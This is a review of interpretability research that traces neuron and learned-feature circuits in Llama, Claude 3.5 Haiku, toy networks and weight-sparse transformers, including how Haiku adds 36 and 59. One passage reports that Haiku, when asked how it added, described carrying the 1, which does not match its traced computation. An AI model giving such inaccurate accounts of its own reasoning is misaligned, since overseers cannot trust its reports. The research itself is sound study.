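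But the descriptions that Arora and colleagues used summarize what activates a neuron across general text, which may differ from its role in the circuit. When they traced addition problems, they found a neuron in layer 28 that contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7, but its automatic description mentions years in text about US presidents. Another neuron contributes when the tens digit is 6, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for much of the 1960s. Each of these neurons may have a single feature, such as "a number in the sixties", that the descriptions miss.

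Neuron 12056 in layer 19, from the agreement circuit, is a similar case. It activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "they can". Its automatic description for positive activations mentions only the Portuguese word "podem". Someone reading that label would not guess that the neuron helps the model choose between "has" and "have".

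Better descriptions would help with such neurons. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama, a language model judged that descriptions built from ROTATE's channels explained activations better than descriptions based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. ROTATE's advantage over one leading method was largest for moderately strong activations, where it won 63–69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, it roughly tied with another method that combined example texts with the neuron's vocabulary scores.

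The capital-city circuit can be understood in outline, but its labelled groups contain only 23 of the 257 neurons, or about 9%. Arora and colleagues chose those 23 because the neurons' descriptions made sense, and they already knew which groups to look for. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and say they have since built an automated system to group and describe them.

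In a stricter test, someone would predict, from the labels and edges alone, how removing a particular neuron would change the model's answer to a new question. For a polysemantic neuron, the test should include questions about its other meanings. The experiment on neuron 8079 covered only questions about capitals, so it doesn't show what else that neuron does.

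## Tracing learned features instead of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A trace through a polysemantic neuron doesn't show which of its features mattered. One way to avoid this problem is to replace the neurons with a larger set of units that each respond to fewer things, and then trace through those units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024.

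### From autoencoders to cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, like those Gorton trained on InceptionV1, rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. These features describe what the layer represents, but not how the model computes the next layer from it. To follow a feature through an MLP, an analyst would still have to trace through the MLP's neurons and their activation functions.

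A transcoder imitates the MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input. It uses many units, only a few of which are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues call these units features, but "learned features" is a safer name because one unit can respond to several properties of the text.

Each learned feature has one list of input weights. Its output is the dot product of these weights with the residual stream if that exceeds a threshold, and zero otherwise. Because a feature computes only one sum, tracing through it doesn't require the rule RelP uses to split credit between the two sums that a gated neuron multiplies.

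In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. It has separate output weights for each:

predicted MLP output at layer ℓ = sum over features s in layers up to ℓ of (aₛ × dₛ,ℓ)

Here aₛ is the feature's activation and dₛ,ℓ is its list of output weights for layer ℓ. Training minimizes the squared prediction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

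λ × sum over features of tanh(c × size of the feature's output weights × aₛ)

The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. The function tanh rises quickly and then levels off. For inputs of 0.5, 3 and 6 it gives 0.46, 0.995 and almost exactly 1, so the penalty is hardly larger for a very active feature than for a fairly active one. The penalty therefore mainly limits how many features are active.

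The cross-layer design merges repeated steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in layer 1. Merging the steps helps avoid the overcounting of inputs that enrichment neurons cause.

But merging can hide part of the computation. In the same example, the separate transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and then the two groups reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this, so Ameisen and colleagues point out that it would be misleading if the original model works that way.

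They trained transcoders on Haiku and on a smaller research model with 18 layers:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Learned features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Normalized prediction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with learned features in place of all its MLPs, its top prediction stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original model got wrong and easy prompts, where it was more than 80% confident. Training also takes a lot of compute. They estimate that a transcoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a processor used for AI training.

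### Building an attribution graph

The transcoder's prediction errors accumulate from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and fix the attention strengths and normalization denominators at their values from that run, as RelP does. They also add an error node at every layer and token position, which supplies the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction.

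The error nodes make the local replacement model's output exactly match the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the learned features are right. Even a transcoder with no features would give an exact match, because the error nodes would supply everything.

The only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, which makes the connections simple to calculate. The edge from a source s to a target t is

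edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where wₛₜ adds up every path from the source's output weights to the target's input weights through the residual stream and the attention heads, leaving out paths through other features. The edges into a target add up to its pre-activation. An edge is therefore a contribution, as in the hand-traced network, with learned features as the upstream units.

Suppose a feature for numbers ending in 9 has an activation of 2 on the token "59" and writes to three MLP layers. An attention head carries these three outputs to the "=" token, where a target feature reads them with effective weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weights sum to 0.6, so the edge between the two features is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If a feature for numbers ending in 6 supplies another 1.0 and an error node supplies 0.3, the target's pre-activation is 2.5. The analyst can trace the two features further back, but not the error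 node, because error nodes have no inputs.

The complete graph also includes the token embeddings and the most likely next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They make every edge positive and divide it by the sum of the edges into its target, so that each target's incoming shares add up to 1. A node's influence on the answer is the product of the shares along a path, added up over all paths. If the matrix A holds the shares, all the influences come from

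B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. For example, suppose the answer gets 0.7 of its input from feature P and 0.3 from feature Q. If one token supplies half of P's input and all of Q's, its influence is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.65.

By default, the method keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves roughly one in ten nodes and one in 500 edges. Many graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so the researchers group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none covered all the groups they needed.

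Influence ignores signs, so it can differ greatly from effect. In the original hand-traced network, the picture with handlebars and a cat gives contributions of 1 from the handlebars and 0.8 and −0.8 from the cat. The handlebars would have an influence of 1/2.6, or 0.38, and the cat 1.6/2.6, or 0.62, although the cat has no effect on the output. It makes sense to keep the cat in the graph, because this shows the two cancelling paths, but not to rank the inputs by influence.

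### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest example is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Haiku completes with 95. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could run all of them and plot which ones activate each learned feature.

The graph shows Haiku working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately:

| What the features respond to | Last digit | Approximate size |
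|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | About 30; about 59 |
| A number to be added | Ends in 9 | About 57 |
| Both numbers together | One ends in 6, the other in 9 | About 36 plus about 60 |
| The sum | Ends in 5 | About 92 |

Features later in the model combine the two routes. An estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5 are enough to give 95, since the next closest number ending in 5 is 85. A third route has intermediate precision. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which does not match the graph.

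The researchers call the features in the third row "lookup table" features because they act like entries in a memorized addition table. The feature for 6 + 9 takes input from features at the token "36" that detect a final 6 and features at "59" that detect a final 9. Attention heads carry this information to the "=" token, partly through the feature for adding a number that ends in 9. The trace ends at the embeddings of the two number tokens, which feed the digit features. *Circuit Tracing* describes a Haiku feature for a final 6 that also responds to "six" and "June".

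The 6 + 9 feature therefore has several substantial inputs that carry different information, which makes it multimodal by the definition used for neurons. It's also monosemantic, because it responds to one combination of digits, like a bicycle neuron that responds to wheels and handlebars together.

There is a mathematical reason why the model needs lookup features. If a feature reads two numbers directly, its pre-activation z is one amount that depends on the first number, plus another that depends on the second, plus a constant. It follows that

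z(1, 4) + z(2, 3) = z(1, 3) + z(2, 4)

Suppose a feature adds a separate input from each digit and is active when the total is above a threshold. A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so at least one of them must also be above the threshold, and the feature would be active for that pair as well. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step, but it can detect particular pairs of digits first and then combine them.

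According to Lindsey and colleagues, the 6 + 9 feature responds to the digits in either order. By the same equation, a feature that read both digits directly and responded to both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 would also have to respond to 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Another step could prevent this, such as inhibition from a feature for 9 + 9.

The feature for sums ending in 5 has alternative inputs, because five pairs of last digits give a final 5: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3, 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. If each pair had one lookup feature and all five contributed equally, N, the effective number of inputs, would be 1 on any one sum but 5 if calculated from contributions averaged over sums from all five pairs. An analyst who traced only 36 + 59 would miss four of the five features. Ameisen and colleagues found some of the others, such as features for 7 + 8, by looking at the weights between features, which are the same for every prompt.

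### Results of the interventions

To test the graph, the researchers changed groups of features in the original model. In the addition experiments they multiplied each group's activation by −1:

| Features multiplied by −1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Final 6 on the token "36" | Haiku answers 98 |
| Final 9 on the token "59" | Haiku answers 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size route weakens, but the last-digit route doesn't |
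| Lookup for 6 + 9 | Predictions spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ends in 95 | Predictions spread over a wider range |

Changing either digit feature suppressed the 6 + 9 feature and the features for a final 5, but left most of the size route intact. This is good evidence that the two routes are largely separate. The exact answers are harder to interpret. Using 9 twice would explain the answer of 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but using 6 twice would not explain why Haiku answered 91 when the 9 was suppressed, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers.

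Multiplying by −1 is also a stronger change than ablation. If a feature contributes 1 to a target, setting it to zero removes 1, while reversing it removes 2. Reversing a feature can therefore show that it affects the target, but exaggerates how much the target normally depends on it. Ameisen and colleagues say they often needed negative values to change the output noticeably, and suspect that the learned features capture only part of each mechanism.

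Lindsey and colleagues also tested the lookup feature outside arithmetic prompts. They noticed that the 6 + 9 feature was active just before the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the correct year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the changes to single digits, because the new last digit was the one they expected and the text contained no sum.

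Part of the agreement between graphs and interventions is guaranteed. The researchers fix the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer at values that include the change, and they also fix the attention strengths. Within that range, a source feature affects a target through the same weights used to calculate the edge. If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the answer, suppressing A will automatically reduce B, so only the effects on C and the answer test the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

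They also repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The neuron study in Llama did not test the links between groups this way.

For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. The influence of one feature on another, calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual change in the second feature's activation. They also applied the same disturbance to the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable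 for short traces than for long ones, such as from a late feature back to the tokens.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Several problems limit what the graphs show for the other prompts.

Error nodes leave gaps in the trace. For a prompt about patent examiners that the model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the answer came from the tokens and 39% from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. The gaps can be much larger on unusual text. Haiku refused a malware request that had scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the request.

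The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with the word "Aunt". A model can predict "Sally" by finding the word that followed "Aunt" the first time. The graph shows information moving from "Sally" to the end of the text, but not that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B, but not how it identified B as the correct answer. In the addition example, the graph shows which digits reach the "=" token, but not why the attention heads moved them there.

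Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for well-known people suppress them. The graph for a question about Michael Jordan would normally omit the suppressed features because they are inactive. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name.

Weights between features seem to offer a way to find every possible input without choosing prompts. But millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights even though they are never active together. In the 18-layer model, this was true of a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by a statistic from real text:

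adjusted weight = weight × average of (aₛ × aₜ) / average of aₜ

This is the source's average contribution, weighted toward text on which the target is strongly active. The weighting removes pairs that are never active together, but it also removes a source that completely silences its target. A feature like h₃ in the hand-traced network, which only inhibits, could disappear from the list.

Learned features do not always match single concepts either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to produce more specific features. Some features are still polysemantic, such as one that responds to the word "rhythm", Michael Jordan and several other unrelated concepts.

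Labels can also be wrong. When the researchers relied on example texts alone, they mistook a 6 + 9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums, but most subjects have no complete list of cases to check. The automatic descriptions of Llama's addition neurons had a similar problem.

### Evidence from other models and teams

The 18-layer model has similar but less precise families of addition features, and gets 98.6% of the sums right compared with Haiku's 100%. Ameisen and colleagues note that earlier work on neurons by Nikankin and others found that language models add numbers using many separate rules of thumb. The graphs also show how these rules connect. The Llama neuron for sums that end in 7 is also consistent with a separate route for the last digit.

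Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently. They found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100, and concluded that models add by rotating around these circles. Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. For example, the last-digit features would correspond to a circle that repeats every 10. But some important features, such as one for sums that start with 95, don't repeat in this way. Ameisen and colleagues concede that some of their less important features could be artefacts of how the transcoder divides up a circular pattern.

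Outside researchers can't repeat the Haiku experiments because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes *circuit-tracer*, a software library released in May 2025 that produces the same kind of graph for popular open models. The library also lets users set learned features to any value and see how the output changes. The neuron traces in Llama are an independent check on the capital-city example.

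### Do learned features explain neurons?

An attribution graph may explain why Haiku answered 95, but it doesn't explain why any particular neuron fired, because it contains no neurons. Even a perfect transcoder wouldn't explain this, because it only has to match the MLP's output, and different neurons can produce the same output. For example, if two neurons have identical output weights, activations of (2, 0) and (0, 2) produce the same MLP output. Exact duplicates are probably rare, but a layer of Llama has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of activations would add the same vector to the stream.

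Defenders of learned features can reply that individual neurons are the wrong thing to explain. If a model spreads one step of a calculation over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated steps, fully explaining one neuron would reveal little about the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues found that both types of transcoder did better than neurons on all their measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability.

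This comparison put neurons at some disadvantage because Ameisen and colleagues made them sparse by setting every neuron below a certain activation to zero, which can remove large contributions. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, and got circuits about as small as those made of autoencoder features. Neurons also need no extra training or error nodes. But Arora and colleagues didn't compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders, and it is unclear whether their result would hold for harder tasks. Ameisen and colleagues still expect neuron graphs to be useful.

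Learned features currently give a clearer account than neurons of how a model adds two numbers, but they are only a partial substitute when the goal is to identify a given neuron's upstream inputs.

An analyst could also combine the two approaches by using a real neuron as the target of the edge formula. The analyst would replace the target feature's input weights with the neuron's and calculate how much each earlier learned feature contributes to the neuron's pre-activation. A gated neuron would need two calculations, one for the gate and one for the linear input. Suppose a neuron's gate receives 1.5 from the feature for a final digit of 6 and 0.5 from error nodes, while its linear input receives 2 from the feature for a final digit of 9. The neuron would be multimodal, and the analyst could trace its labelled inputs back to the number tokens. A quarter of the gate's input would remain unexplained.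 The analyst could then test the trace by suppressing each digit feature in the original model and measuring the neuron's activation.

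## Tests on networks whose wiring is known or sparse

Analysts can ablate an upstream unit to check that it matters to a neuron in InceptionV1 or Llama, but nobody knows the complete list of features that the neuron combines, so a plausible trace can be wrong without anyone noticing. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes this lack of ground truth as a persistent bottleneck for interpretability research.

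The correct answers for the hand-traced network were known only because the network was invented. Some researchers get something similar for trained networks by choosing the features or logic that the network has to learn. They then know what it should compute, but not how. Others force most of a network's weights to zero, which lets them list every connection into a neuron, though they still have to find out what the connections are for.

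### Engineered monosemanticity

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) chose the features themselves. They generated lists of 512 features, with about eight present at a time, and compressed each list into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover the 512 features. To score a neuron, they divided its activation for its strongest feature by the sum of its activations for each feature alone. A neuron that outputs 1 for one feature and 0.25 for each of four others would score 0.5. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

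Changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same error but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and five had two. These neurons had negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started every bias near −1, which reliably produced mostly monosemantic networks. About 64 highly polysemantic neurons still remained, and they mainly adjust the network's confidence in its output.

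The monosemantic neurons are still multimodal because each takes input from the 64 compressed numbers, and each of those numbers mixes many features. The neuron's weights cancel most of the mixture, as in the wheels-and-cats example, and its negative bias removes much of the rest. The study shows that good performance doesn't always require polysemantic neurons, at least when a network has more neurons than features.

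### Reading a formula from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, chose the logic instead. They trained small networks on true-or-false formulas such as

(x₃ AND x₁₁) OR (x₉ AND x₁₃) OR (x₂ AND x₆) OR …

This formula pairs 16 inputs into eight ANDs. The network has one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. The hidden neurons receive the inputs directly, so tracing one to the first layer takes a single step. But the raw weights look nothing like eight pairs.

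Adler and colleagues propose that the network computes each AND on a set of several neurons, which they call a "feature channel". An invented network with three ANDs and three neurons shows how this works:

| AND | Neurons that carry it |
|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 2 |
| C and D | 2 and 3 |
| E and F | 1 and 3 |

Every neuron has a bias of −1 and a weight of 1 on each of its inputs, so neuron 1 computes ReLU(A + B + E + F − 1). The output is the sum of the three neurons' activations.

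| True inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C and E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A threshold of 1.5 on the total accepts A with B and rejects A with C. Neuron 2's output alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because it is 1 for both. The pairing shows up only when several neurons are considered together, since A and B feed the same two neurons while A and C share just one.

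The last row is an error because its total is 3 although none of the ANDs is true. The trained networks reduce such errors with neurons that have negative output weights and fire when one member of a pair is present without the other. Adler and colleagues call these neurons "negative witnesses". In the invented network, a fourth neuron could compute ReLU(A + C + E − B − D − F) and subtract the result from the total. This would lower the last row's total to 0 and leave the first row's at 2. Other false combinations would need negative witnesses with different signs on their inputs.

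Adler and colleagues read the sets from the trained network by taking the neurons with positive output weights and finding those with positive weights from both inputs in a pair. For example, neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15 carry x₃ AND x₁₁, and neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14 carry x₉ AND x₁₃. All the neurons with positive output weights have clearly negative biases, which conjunctions of positive inputs require.

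This reading used the known formula to put each pair side by side. Recovering the formula from the weights alone is a harder test. Adler and colleagues took the absolute values of each input's weights into the 16 neurons and looked for the other input whose absolute weights correlated most closely with them. They ignored signs because the two members of a pair tend to have matching signs in positive witnesses and opposite signs in negative ones.

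The researchers tested the method on ten random formulas for each combination of network size and amount of training data. When there was enough data for the network to learn its formula well, the method almost always recovered every pair. This is a much stronger check than a plausible description, because the researchers knew the correct pairs and could detect any errors. But the method assumes that each input belongs to exactly one pair, and it finds only which inputs go together, not how the network combines them.

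### Why one neuron serves several ANDs

Neuron 4 in the trained network helps compute four ANDs, so it has positive weights from eight inputs. If those weights were equal, N, the effective number of inputs calculated from the positive weights, would be 8, and any two of the eight inputs would activate the neuron equally. Only four of these 28 pairs are ANDs in the formula. Adler and colleagues note that neuron 4 responds about as strongly to x₃ with x₄, which belong to different ANDs, as to x₃ with x₁₁.

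A complete and correct trace of neuron 4 therefore doesn't show which features it helps to compute, so an analyst has to compare it with other neurons. The inputs x₃ and x₁₁ share six positive neurons, while x₃ and x₄ share only neurons 0 and 4.

The network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs, so it could have given each AND its own neuron instead of reusing neurons in this way. Sixteen neurons can form 65,535 sets, only 16 of which contain a single neuron. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping sets because there are so many more of them. They haven't proved this, but it fits Jermyn and colleagues' finding that training can reach either polysemantic or monosemantic solutions with the same error.

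### How many features fit

Adler and colleagues then used ANDs of four inputs and increased the number of ANDs until the networks failed. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, an average of 14 neurons carried each AND. If the signs were random, only about 2 would, because about 32 neurons had positive output weights and each would have a 1 in 16 chance of positive signs for all four inputs.

They also estimated how large the sets can be. Suppose there are j neurons, l inputs and k ANDs. If half of the neurons have positive output weights, and half of the weights into those neurons are positive, there are jl/4 positive weights to use. Each AND needs four of them in every neuron that carries it, so the average set size is about

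jl / (16k)

The average is 2 for a network with 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 ANDs. In networks of three sizes, errors began to build up when the average fell below a value between 1.5 and 2, which happened when there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

This is good evidence that the networks depend on the sets, but the formula isn't a strict limit, because it ignores weights that several ANDs share. With 32 neurons and 64 ANDs, the formula gives 1, which is about what random signs would give, so we can learn little from the average set size about how that network works.

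Most of these experiments used a single hidden layer. In a deeper network, the next layer would receive the overlapping sets instead of clean inputs, and an analyst would have to separate them before continuing the trace. Adler and colleagues propose a way to do this one layer at a time, but call their results so far preliminary.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI made tracing easier by changing the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and usually reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They generally left each neuron at least four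 nonzero weights so that fewer neurons would stop working.

Weight sparsity changes which neurons count as upstream. In Llama, almost every earlier neuron has at least a small effective weight on a later one. In a weight-sparse model, a neuron can affect a later one directly only if it writes to a residual stream channel that the later neuron reads. Most pairs share no such channel, so their effective weight is exactly zero. Individual channels are also more meaningful in a weight-sparse model, because rotating the stream's coordinates would destroy the sparsity.

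To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could reach a target error when the activation of each unit outside the set was replaced with its average. The units were individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to the residual stream. At the same task error, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with similar general performance.

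### From a closing quote to the tokens

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Traced backwards, it runs as follows:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Output | The model predicts a single or double closing quote |
| Attention head in layer 10 | The head finds the opening quote and copies its type to the current position |
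| Two neurons in the first MLP | One detects either kind of opening quote; the other is positive for double and negative for single |
| Token embeddings | The two tokens that open a string, each a bracket followed by a quote |

The first neuron determines where the attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku hold attention fixed, so they would show only the copied information. In this network, the analyst can also trace why the head attended to the opening quote.

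The first neuron responds to either of two tokens, so it has alternative inputs but represents one feature, "an opening quote". The same two tokens have opposite effects on the second neuron. Listing the upstream tokens without the signs of their effects would make the two neurons look alike.

The description simplifies the model slightly by treating the query, the current token's side of the attention calculation, as constant. Gao and colleagues tested this on the whole training distribution. Holding the query constant increased the model's error, but only by about 18% of the increase caused by removing it.

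The trace is also specific to this task. The four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the circuit's units have a single meaning across the training data. A full account of the two neurons would also have to cover the other connections.

### Predicting a mistake

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's activation over all preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. This suggests a weakness, because the average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In a made-up example, a nested list with two open brackets in 80 tokens would average 0.025, which is lower than the 0.05 for a flat list with one open bracket in 20 tokens.

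Gao and colleagues tested the unpruned model on long nested lists and, as predicted, it failed to close them correctly. They could also make it add an extra bracket to a flat list by putting unmatched brackets in an earlier comment. These are some of the best tests of a trace in this area because they use the circuit to predict errors on new inputs.

This circuit was harder to isolate than the one for quotes. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be difficult to trace for someone who didn't already know the task.

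### Small circuits that misdescribe the network

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the method on short English sentences and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then gave the pruning algorithm a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The algorithm found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

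The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the algorithm must have built the circuit from parts that do other things. With many units to choose from, the algorithm can keep a combination whose effects happen to add up to the desired answer.

Drori found the same problem on sensible tasks. In one circuit for pronouns, an attention head attended equally to every word, but in the complete model it attended mainly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining units were active almost only on names. Pruning also changed what other units represented. One responded negatively to female names in the circuit and positively to male names in the complete model.

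Some circuits also failed on new sentences. Drori pruned a model on sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the correct pronoun matched the first name. A circuit can solve these by detecting the gender of the second name and predicting the opposite pronoun. When both names had the same gender, many circuits almost always predicted the wrong pronoun, although the complete model gave the right one an average probability of 81%.

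Drori blames the pruning algorithm and doesn't take the results as evidence against weight-sparse training. Drori also set removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The quote and bracket circuits have better support, since Gao and colleagues checked their units by hand and tested the bracket prediction on the complete model. But the nonsense circuit shows that pruning can pick out the wrong connections even when all of them are known.

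### The cost of sparse weights

Making a model sparser reduces its capability. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. AI processors multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, but they lose most of that speed when zeros are scattered through the blocks. Larger models offer a better balance between capability and circuit size, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They don't expect the method to produce frontier models or fully explain existing ones.

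### Whether the results carry over to dense networks

These networks are arguably easy to trace because the researchers removed what makes ordinary networks hard to trace. Training with few connections may lead to a different algorithm, so someone could understand a sparse model without learning anything about a dense one.

A test of individual weights supports the sceptic. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only elsewhere undid at most 25%.

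| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense language model | 0.4% |

Reading single weights therefore hardly works in dense models. In sparse models, it also fails for most of the surviving weights, though about a quarter of those with large effects passed.

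Circuits may carry over from sparse to dense models better than weights do. Dense models of similar capability also made mistakes on long nested lists, which suggests that they use a similar average, although they could fail for other reasons. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. They changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second example, about the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked and used a four-layer model.

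A more practical extension works on a dense model without changing how it is trained. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB, which adds a row of new units between the matrix's inputs and outputs. For example, if four inputs each connect to the same four outputs with a weight of 1, there are 16 connections. One new unit that adds up the four inputs and passes the sum to the four outputs gives the same result with eight connections.

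Yan and colleagues applied this method to single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. It matched the accuracy of transcoders using less than 1% as much data, and typically needed fewer connections to perform the test tasks. In GPT-2 Small they replaced every attention and MLP matrix, but had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from accumulating. Sparse tracing takes far fewer resources with this method. However, a unit with few connections isn't necessarily meaningful. Yan and colleagues judge circuits by keeping or removing selected units, and the nonsense circuit passed that kind of test. It is also unclear how much dense models need the extra step, since Arora and colleagues found fairly small circuits in Llama's own neurons.

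Researchers can also use networks with known units to test the tools they apply to dense models. Korznikov and colleagues trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at once. The weights are dense, but each MLP's output is a sum of eight known directions. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder trained on one of these MLPs should recover those directions.

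| Method | Error in predicting the layer's output | Average cosine similarity to the true output directions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 |

This result supports the use of transcoders for tracing, but a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A transcoder can predict a layer's output almost perfectly and still get the layer's units substantially wrong. Korznikov and colleagues also gave both methods the correct number of units, which nobody knows for an ordinary model. Success in this test would not guarantee success on a dense network, but a method that struggles under such favourable conditions is unlikely to do better when the correct units are unknown.

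The same model provides partial ground truth for dense neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, then measured which neurons in the two layers tend to be active together. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's associations. One dense neuron combined four unrelated functions, including predicting parts of the body and expressions of time.

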